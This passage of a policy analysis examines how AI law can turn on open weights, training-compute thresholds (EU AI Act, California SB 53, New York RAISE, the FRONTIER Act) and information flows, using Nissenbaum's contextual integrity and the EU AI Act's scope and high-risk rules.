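Open-source developers worried instead that the EU rule would cover too much. Before the EU adopted the rule, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could go beyond its aim, particularly for open-source AI. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, wanted the ban to cover only systems whose suppliers neither install adequate safeguards nor act against misuse. It proposed judging a system by its functions, possible applications, objectives and training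 data. Of these, the functions and training data are properties of the artifact.

The adopted rule's allowance for open-source releases partly addresses this concern, but developers of open weights must still build safeguards that they know some users will remove. The sensible reading is that developers must make removal take real effort, and that anyone who removes the safeguards and passes the model on becomes responsible for the new version. If regulators instead held the original developer responsible for every altered copy, the safeguards rule would amount to a ban on releasing the weights of image models.

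### What a ban on open weights would do to confidential work

A legislator who wanted a less complicated test could treat open-weight models as the risky category. The simplest such rule would forbid businesses to use any model whose weights people can download.

The law firm would then have to delete its local summariser and send the client's letter to a hosted closed model. The rule would take the local option away from the people who handle the most sensitive papers. A large bank might persuade a developer to install a closed model on the bank's own hardware, but a firm of five solicitors probably couldn't. The rule wouldn't affect the offender at home, because he already has a copy of the model and doesn't intend to obey.

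Many firms already keep their files and e-mail with a cloud company, so using a hosted model under a good contract may add little privacy risk for a routine letter. The rule would matter more for documents that a client won't allow outside the building, or for a hospital whose only practical host is in another country.

A legislator could also forbid developers to publish weights. This is more likely to affect criminals, because it applies before they have a copy, but it works only for future models and where the law applies. It would also deprive the law firm of the option to run a model locally, though a little more slowly, as its local model falls behind the hosted ones.

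The UK offence is narrower than either of these. It doesn't cover the firm's summariser, because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse images. A rule about the artifact can single out models by what someone has done to them, without treating every downloadable model as dangerous.

### Which harms access predicts

Access to the weights predicts harm well when a developer's refusals and monitoring are the main obstacle and the user can do the rest alone. Producing abuse images meets both conditions, because someone who has a suitable model without safeguards needs only a computer.

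Access to the weights is a weaker predictor for fraud, because a hosted model will also write a polite letter asking a customer to confirm her bank details. Honest banks send such letters too, so a refusal would rarely be justified. Finding victims and collecting the money are harder for a fraudster than writing the letter. For help with biological weapons, access matters if the model can provide information that is difficult to find elsewhere and the user has the skill and equipment to act on it.

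Access to the weights makes no difference to many everyday harms. A model that tends to reject older job applicants or overlook filing deadlines in clients' letters will do so whether it runs on the developer's servers or the user's own machine. Any unlawful copying during training has already happened by the time the developer decides whether to publish the weights. A rule against open weights would often make confidentiality harder to protect, because users can run open models on their own machines without sending data to the developer.

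Access to the weights also matters little if the model can't do anything dangerous. Regulators don't need to worry about a small model that sorts e-mail into folders, even if anyone can download it. A rule meant for open releases that could do serious damage needs some measure of the model's capabilities, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute.

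## Training compute as a legal test

A developer can count the operations in a training run far more easily than it can find out what the finished model can do. The EU, California and New York therefore use training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), to pick out the models that need extra scrutiny.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a compute threshold can prompt an audit or a risk assessment before training starts, which is much of its appeal. There is no model to test at that stage, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use because it has to arrange the chips in advance. According to the paper, the rest of the industry should face little burden, because only a few companies are capable of the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

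Compute has also been a decent guide to capability. When developers use more compute, a model's errors in predicting text fall by a fairly predictable amount. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this as one reason compute became a reasonable proxy, and adds that compute is easy to count and comes from chips that few companies make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes that governments be able to pause dangerous training, recommends compute over tests of a model's abilities as the main trigger, because testers can overlook a danger that nobody has thought of.

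*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious about thresholds, because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold can put two nearly identical models in different legal categories.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses for each token, or fragment of text), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, every active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more operations per active weight.

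Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, Moonshot trained the same base model on about 15 trillion more tokens, bringing the total to about 6 × 10^24 operations. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion weights for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

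These figures cover only the main training run. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. The formula leaves out the compute used to generate those attempts. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved.

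Outsiders can't do either calculation for most closed models because the developers don't publish the inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators in all the jurisdictions it compares rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### The thresholds

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 | Generates language, or turns text into images or video | The Commission normally treats it as a general-purpose model |
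| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None, but the provider can rebut the presumption | The Act presumes a systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | A different company makes the change | The modifier normally becomes a provider |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | None | Basic duties for a "frontier developer" |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Further duties for a "large frontier developer" |

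The lowest of these figures, 10^23 FLOP, is only an indication, because the rules exclude models above it that lack significant generality and can cover models below it that do a wide range of tasks well. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would have about 17 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines give eight example models, which have 600 million to 3.8 billion weights and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

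The 10^25 threshold has more serious consequences. Extra duties apply from the moment a model reaches it, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that the model will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider.

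The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. K2 and K2.5 both fall below 10^25 by the estimates above, so an open licence matters more for them than for Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model would get no open-source relief under any licence unless Meta rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

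### When a modified model gets a new provider

People who download K2 and train it further take on a provider's duties under EU rules if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The new provider then has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

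Training K2 further on 100 million tokens of the law firm's old letters would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The threshold for K2 is about 10^24 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much, so the firm would remain a user of someone else's model. If a different company had turned K2 into K2.5, it would have become a provider, because it would have used almost as much compute as Moonshot used for the original. The rule doesn't apply to Moonshot itself. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the one-third rule applies only to other companies.

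The result is sensible for the law firm, which would probably change little except the model's style. But training away a model's refusals also takes very little compute, and that change can matter a great deal. The rule is better at sparing small businesses than at detecting dangerous modifications.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with as many active weights as K2 would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach it, over thirty times as many as K2 did. The act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so a company that only fine-tunes someone else's very large model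 seems to fall outside the law.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that includes its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack.

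A large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments. Because these duties depend on revenue, a start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without having to write a plan. Legislators originally set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They raised it to address opponents' concerns and also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation.

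New York started with a different test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. That definition would have covered the rich start-up. The amended act, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, replaced it with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

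The two laws still differ in places. The amended text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. It also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership and contact details with a new office and to pay towards that office's costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

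### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these laws but had not done so by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the two main attempts to override them so far, neither of which is a statute. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict.

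The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of six House members introduced in July. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but defines its higher tiers by a developer's revenue and AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and must hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures. The rich start-up would probably still escape the higher tiers until its revenue passed $50 million.

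As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315, as the targets. In November Trahan, one of the sponsors, called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules. Someone would then have to decide whether a $500 million revenue test is stricter than a $50 million revenue test combined with a spending test.

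### Where compute and capability separate

All these laws are based on the assumption that a model with more training compute is probably more capable. The figures below are some evidence against it. The last column shows the scores that developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | Released | Compute of the main training run (6ND) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
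| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 88% |

Llama used the most training compute of the five models and is the only one above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, yet it has the lowest score. One test of science knowledge can't measure danger, however, and the compute formula leaves out the later reinforcement learning.

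**Better algorithms.** Developers keep getting the same ability from less compute through better data, better model designs and more efficient training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years.

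Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which is a tenfold increase in about 20 months. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, as the EU's presumption is, a fixed threshold therefore becomes over-inclusive as ordinary models pass it. For a law meant to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold becomes under-inclusive as smaller models learn to do the same thing. Raising it to exclude ordinary models would also exempt more of the models that can cause the harm.

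In early 2025 a team led from Stanford University took an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a stronger Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score in a mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it work longer.

Lawmakers know about this method, called distillation. The original New York bill, also published by the New York State Senate, covered any model that a developer produced by distilling a frontier model, regardless of its own compute. The amended act has no such clause. The EU's Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but it doesn't mention the compute that somebody else used to train the stronger model, which is by far the larger amount. (Distillation also worries governments that restrict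 exports, because a foreign company can learn from a model without ever obtaining its weights.)

**Reasoning at run time.** A model can do better on a hard problem if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, or if it makes many attempts and picks the best. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3 and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length. R1 solved 80% of the problems from the same mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3. By DeepSeek's figures, this extra training used about 5% as much chip time as training V3. SB 53 would count the extra training, but it adds little to the total. If another company had trained V3's weights in the same way, the compute it used would also have been far below the EU's one-third threshold.

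*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute. If the two had equal weight, a model with a hundredth of another's training compute could match it by using a hundred times as much compute at run time. Ansari (2026) gives a similar illustration in *Beyond Training*, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that reasons heavily at run time matches one trained with 10^26 FLOP that does not. He also points out that tools and persistent memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent.

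A measure that combined training and run-time compute would be hard to use as a legal threshold. Training compute is a property of the artifact, fixed by the time the developer releases the model, but run-time compute depends on the user, who may run the model for two seconds on a letter and two hours on a proof. A regulator would have to decide which of these uses to count toward the threshold.

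**Narrow scientific models.** Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute in California, predicts DNA sequences. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the EU's lower threshold. It still doesn't meet the Commission's criterion, because it generates DNA rather than language, images or video. SB 53 wouldn't cover such a model at any size, because the law's definition requires "generality of output".

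This omission matters because narrow models can be harmful. In September 2025 scientists announced that they had used versions of Evo to design 16 working viruses. These infect only bacteria, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but a less careful developer might include them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this risk by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 operations rather than the 10^26 it set for others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

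Compute is still informative. If one developer trains two models with the same methods in the same year, the one with more compute will usually be better, and companies wouldn't pay for enormous training runs otherwise. But compute works best for comparing models of the same age and type, so a permanent compute threshold is a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

### The threshold as a first filter

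Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. They want to use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and other methods to assess how dangerous those models are. Ansari agrees that thresholds are useful for identifying such models, but finds them insufficient on their own. The strength of this defence depends on what each law does once a model crosses its threshold.

The EU law fits it fairly well. A provider above 10^25 can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. If Meta had to defend Llama 3.1 405B today, it could reasonably point out that much smaller models are more capable. Providers of models that remain in the category must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. Designation is the weak point, because the Commission has to notice a dangerous model before it can act, and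 models below 10^25 don't trigger automatic notification. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology changes, but Ansari still listed it at 10^25 in September 2026.

California's SB 53 relies more on the compute threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations cannot rebut its status, and the state cannot designate a model below the threshold. The lack of a rebuttal matters little because the basic duties are light. A company that trains a huge but mediocre model has to publish the model's release date and a list of languages, which takes almost no effort. Large developers also face a capability test, but they design it themselves by setting their own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

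The second omission is more serious, because the developer of a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations has no duties under the act and is only encouraged to report incidents. Legislators wrote into the act that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, taking into account whether outsiders could verify them, but only the legislature can change the definitions. New York's new office will also make recommendations in its annual reports, starting in 2028.

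The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official change the thresholds by regulation, which is much faster. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the official could only raise them. Raising them would exempt ordinary models as training runs grow, but it would not cover capable models that need less compute. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the threshold. This restriction is hard to justify for an emergency power, because the government would already have direct evidence of danger and would no longer need compute as a proxy.

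### Compute and the client's letter

K2's training compute, like its licence, is the same whether the law firm runs the model on its own machines or sends the client's letter to Moonshot's servers, because Moonshot finished training K2 before the client wrote the letter.

Training compute is a poor guide even to whether the firm could keep the letter in the office by running the model there. K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion weights for each token, but a computer running it has to store all of them, which takes roughly a terabyte of memory and an expensive server. An ordinary model with 32 billion weights in total, trained on the same number of tokens, would have the same training compute and could run on a good workstation.

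The duties triggered by the thresholds don't fill this gap. The short report that SB 53 requires covers the model's languages and intended uses, but not how long the developer keeps users' prompts or whether it trains on them. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights if someone dies or is injured as a result. It doesn't include a leak of chat histories like the one at DeepSeek in January 2025.

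## Information flow as a legal test, and the EU rule on where outputs are used

A patient who uses a chatbot needs to know who will receive what she types, and on what terms. She can't learn this from the model's licence, its training compute or whether its weights are available. A law that protects her based on this flow of information needs a precise way to describe it.

### Contextual integrity

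The most influential description of information flow is the theory of contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and restated in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019).

For Nissenbaum, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, education or friendship. A tenant who tells her landlord what she earns keeps her privacy even though her income is no longer secret, because landlords and tenants both expect this. If the landlord told her ex-husband, that would probably break the norms.

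To compare a flow with the norms, Nissenbaum describes it by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a sale.

People count in their roles, so a woman may tell Dr Martin about her depression as his patient but not as his tenant.

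Leaving out a parameter can hide a change. A street camera changes the transmission principle, because people in the street can normally see who is looking at them, and with a camera they can't. Defenders of the cameras leave this out when they argue that any passer-by could see the same people. Nissenbaum also cites survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, which suggest that people care about all five parameters and differ in how they interpret vaguer descriptions. For example, a hospital rule of "no patient data in AI tools" doesn't specify a recipient or any conditions, so one nurse might think it forbids a model on the hospital's own computers and another might not.

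### A patient asks a chatbot

Suppose a woman asks a consumer chatbot whether she can keep taking lithium while she tries for a baby. She could have asked her doctor the same question.

| Parameter | Asking her doctor | Asking the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient | The patient |
| Recipient | The doctor | The chatbot company and perhaps its contractors |
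| Type of information | Her medicine and her plan to have a child | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | On the company's terms, which may allow training unless she opts out |

A rule based only on whether information is "sensitive" would treat the two conversations alike, although they differ in who receives the information and what the recipient may do with it. If the doctor typed the question into the chatbot for her, the sender would change too, and she might never find out.

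The type of information can be hard to classify because one type can reveal another. The woman doesn't name an illness, but doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so a reader can guess. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which people derive more revealing data from less revealing data. She worries most about raw data at the bottom of the chain, such as mouse clicks, which seem to mean nothing and so have no norms attached.

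The context determines whether the flow to the chatbot company is appropriate, and it isn't obvious which context a chatbot belongs to. If it belongs to healthcare, the woman could expect confidentiality. Nissenbaum and others have compared search engines to public libraries, which also keep readers' records private. If a chatbot is more like an online shop, she should expect the company to use what she types to improve its products.

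Healthcare seems the best comparison. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and sometimes other people's. A woman who doesn't trust the chatbot might likewise not mention the lithium and get a worse answer. But an hour later she might use the same chatbot to plan a holiday, and a company can't easily apply different norms to each message.

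In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum rejects the simpler test of whether a person agreed to a company's terms, because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She thinks clearer privacy policies can't fix this, and wants substantive limits on what companies collect and share.

### Whose norms?

A theory built on existing norms might protect bad customs and block useful changes. Nissenbaum replies that her theory presumes only at first that existing norms are right. When a new practice breaks a norm, she would compare the two by whose interests they serve, by general values such as fairness and freedom, and by the purposes of the context. In health care, those purposes can even count against the patient, for example by supporting a duty to report an infectious disease to health officials.

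Nissenbaum gives existing norms this advantage because she presumes they reflect a "settled accommodation" of competing interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since powerful people shape customs, and hopes her method would expose such cases. Her reply is weak for chatbots, because their customs are only a few years old and come largely from the companies' terms.

People also disagree about the norms. Nissenbaum concedes that the purposes of a context are often its most controversial part. For example, people dispute whether doctors should steer patients' choices. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis cites several critics who find the theory too ambiguous. One of them, James Rule, doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

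Diamantis also objects that, in practice, a complicated standard favours whoever can afford the best lawyers, usually the company in privacy cases. If a search engine is treated like a library, it shouldn't share people's search histories. But under Nissenbaum's theory, the company could still win by persuading a judge that sharing them helps people with their research. Diamantis proposes no alternative and accepts that other theories may be worse.

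Much of this objection disappears if legislators settle the norm themselves. Nissenbaum allows readers to accept her five parameters without her method for evaluating norms, so a legislator could use the parameters as a drafting checklist. A statute might forbid chatbot companies to train on users' health questions without separate consent. In this example, the users are both senders and subjects, the companies are recipients, health questions are the information type, and separate consent is the transmission principle. Judges would then apply a rule instead of a theory, although the companies would no doubt lobby the legislators.

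The list may also need to include how the recipient uses the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add this, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get data it isn't allowed to receive by buying the company that holds it.

### The flows in one request

The patient's question can set off seven flows, and different evidence is relevant to each.

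| Flow | Evidence | What an outsider usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the provider | Privacy policy, network traffic from her device | Where the text goes after the first server |
| Storage | Retention terms, account settings | Whether copies remain in backups or safety records |
| Human review | Contract, the provider's access logs | Who opened the conversation, and why |
| Reuse for training | Opt-out setting, the provider's training records | Whether her text was in a particular training run |
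| Passage to subcontractors and tools | List of subcontractors, logs of requests to tools | What each of them kept |
| Output to the user | Her own chat history | Very little |
| Output that affects a third person | The user's e-mails and records of decisions | Whether AI played any part |

If a log is complete and unaltered, it is better evidence of what happened than the provider's promises in a contract or the settings the user chose. But the provider holds most of the logs.

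The patient can't tell whether a company deletes her question or keeps it, because she gets the same answer either way. She could ask a later model to repeat her words, but its failure to do so would prove little, since models can't recite most of the text they learn from. The third person, a rejected job applicant, is even worse off. The applicant has no account, contract or chat history with the chatbot company, and may not suspect that anyone used AI.

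A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can check where its data goes much more easily, because it can record all the network traffic or unplug the network cable. So open weights can let the user verify where data goes, although they don't determine it.

For hosted systems, someone with legal powers has to inspect the company. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives such powers to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it, or preserve data and documents. It can also inspect premises and copy records. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

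These powers mainly cover systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office may use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it cannot generally use these powers to enforce a company's promise to delete the patient's question.

Regulators have similar trouble checking artifact properties that companies keep secret. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

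### Article 2(1)(c) and the Paris employer

The AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU and to deployers based there. Under Article 2(1)(c), it also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This is a test of information flow, because it depends on where the output goes.

The EU rule on where outputs are used is meant to stop companies from circumventing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Recital 22* page. An EU company could otherwise send data abroad, have a foreign contractor process it with a high-risk system, and get the results back without anyone supplying or using the system in the EU.

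Suppose an employer in Paris has 400 applicants for a job. It sends their CVs to a recruiter in Toronto, who scores them with software from a company in Texas and returns a ranked list. The employer interviews the top 20. The Texan company has never sold its software in the EU, and the recruiter runs it in Canada. The employer might argue that it isn't a deployer because it used a list, not an AI system. Article 2(1)(c) brings the Texan company under the Act as a provider and the recruiter as a deployer. Without that provision, the Act might not apply to anyone involved.

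Small changes to the case show what the rule depends on:

| Applicants live in | Recruiter | Employer | Does the Act apply to the recruiter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Toronto | Paris | Yes, because the employer uses the output in the EU |
| Morocco | Toronto | Paris | Yes, for the same reason |
| France | Toronto | Toronto | Probably not |
| Canada | Paris | Toronto | Yes, because the recruiter is a deployer based in the EU |

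In the third row, the software rejects a woman in Lyon, but the employer uses her score in Toronto. The Commission's second reason for the rule is to protect people located in the EU, so the rule seems under-inclusive here, unless the rejection e-mail she opens in Lyon counts as use of the output there. Data protection law may help her, because it has separate rules on where personal data goes.

None of these answers would change if the Texan company switched to a different model. The rule has gaps, however. The Act doesn't apply to a system outside the EU whose output people in the EU use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign public authorities that work with the EU under law-enforcement agreements, if their country offers adequate safeguards. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers of AI systems, not developers of general-purpose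 models. If the Texan company built its software on somebody else's model, the output rule alone wouldn't make the model's developer a provider under the Act.

### The high-risk list

Article 2 determines whether the Act applies, but not how much a company has to do. If the recruiter had used AI only to translate the job advertisement, the Act would still apply but would impose hardly any duties. The heavy duties depend on whether the system is high-risk, which depends on its purpose, a criterion close to the "use" parameter that Datta proposed.

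Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
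- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes.

The employment entry in Annex III covers systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it includes the Texan software. The Commission can add uses to the annex without a new act of Parliament.

The system's classification stays the same even though a manager in Paris takes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and therefore doesn't change its classification. This is sensible, because a manager who reads only the top 20 applications won't notice a good candidate whom the software ranked 300th. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, are sceptical of human oversight because AI systems often produce too many results for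 people to check each one, and rare errors may not show up in a sample.

Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions, any one of which can be enough. In hiring, they might work like this:

- **A narrow procedural task.** The software files each CV under the job it is for.
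- **Improving finished human work.** It corrects the grammar in a manager's interview notes.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** It flags marks that differ from an interview panel's usual marking, and a person reviews them.
- **A preparatory task.** It translates CVs before anyone reads them.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which roughly means automatically evaluating them using their personal data. Scoring applicants is a clear example, so the Texan company can't use the exceptions even if it calls its scores "preparatory".

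Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their assessment before they release the system, and they must register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the database entry, but national authorities can still request the full assessment.

For systems that remain high-risk, the business federation FEDIL lists duties including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and automatic logging. A regulator that can get the logs from Toronto could use them to help establish what the software did with the 400 CVs.

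### When somebody changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company that buys an AI system takes over the provider's duties if it changes the system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. It also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

Suppose the Paris employer buys software that matches staff to training courses and reconfigures it to score job applicants. The employer then replaces the original company as the system's provider. As amended by the Omnibus, Article 25 requires the original company to hand over enough documentation, disclose known failures and give the employer access for testing. Authorities can fine the company if it refuses. But the company owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

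As with the law firm that used one hosted model for letters and for job applications, the information flows could stay the same throughout.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The rules on scope already apply, but most high-risk duties don't.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, including Article 2(1)(c) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
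| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. From December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

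A system already on the EU market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether the exemption could cover the Texan software, because it has never been on the EU market.

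### Output that somebody forwards

Suppose the Toronto recruiter scores candidates for a job at a Canadian company's Toronto office. The company later forwards the scores to its Paris branch, which uses them to fill a different job. Neither the recruiter nor the Texan software company knows about this.

The Act applies to both of them under Article 2(1)(c) because the output "is used in the Union". Recital 22, however, refers to output that "is intended to be used in the Union", and neither of them intended that. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) describes this difference as small but material. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles but don't let them override the text, so the recruiter can't safely rely on the recital.

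The literal reading is harsh because a provider must meet many of its high-risk duties before it supplies the system, and the Texan company can't do that after a stranger forwards an e-mail. But a test of actual intention would give companies a reason not to ask where their scores end up. A better reading would probably cover companies that knew or should have known that their outputs would be used in the EU. The Texan company would then be responsible if its client was obviously hiring for Paris, but not if someone forwarded an e-mail that it had no reason to expect. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

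The recruiter could forbid clients from using its scores in the EU. The ban would be good evidence of its intention, but it wouldn't stop anyone from forwarding the scores.

It is also unclear when information derived from an output stops counting as output. The Canadian company might send Paris only the names of three finalists, without their scores. The software would still have determined who was on the list, but a regulator in Paris would see only three names that a person could have chosen. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them, but the mark is lost when somebody copies three names into an e-mail.

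### A chatbot with no declared purpose

The high-risk list works best for specialised products, whose makers have to describe what they sell. It works less well when, for example, the manager of a Paris bakery pastes 30 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, because the chatbot's maker has never mentioned hiring.

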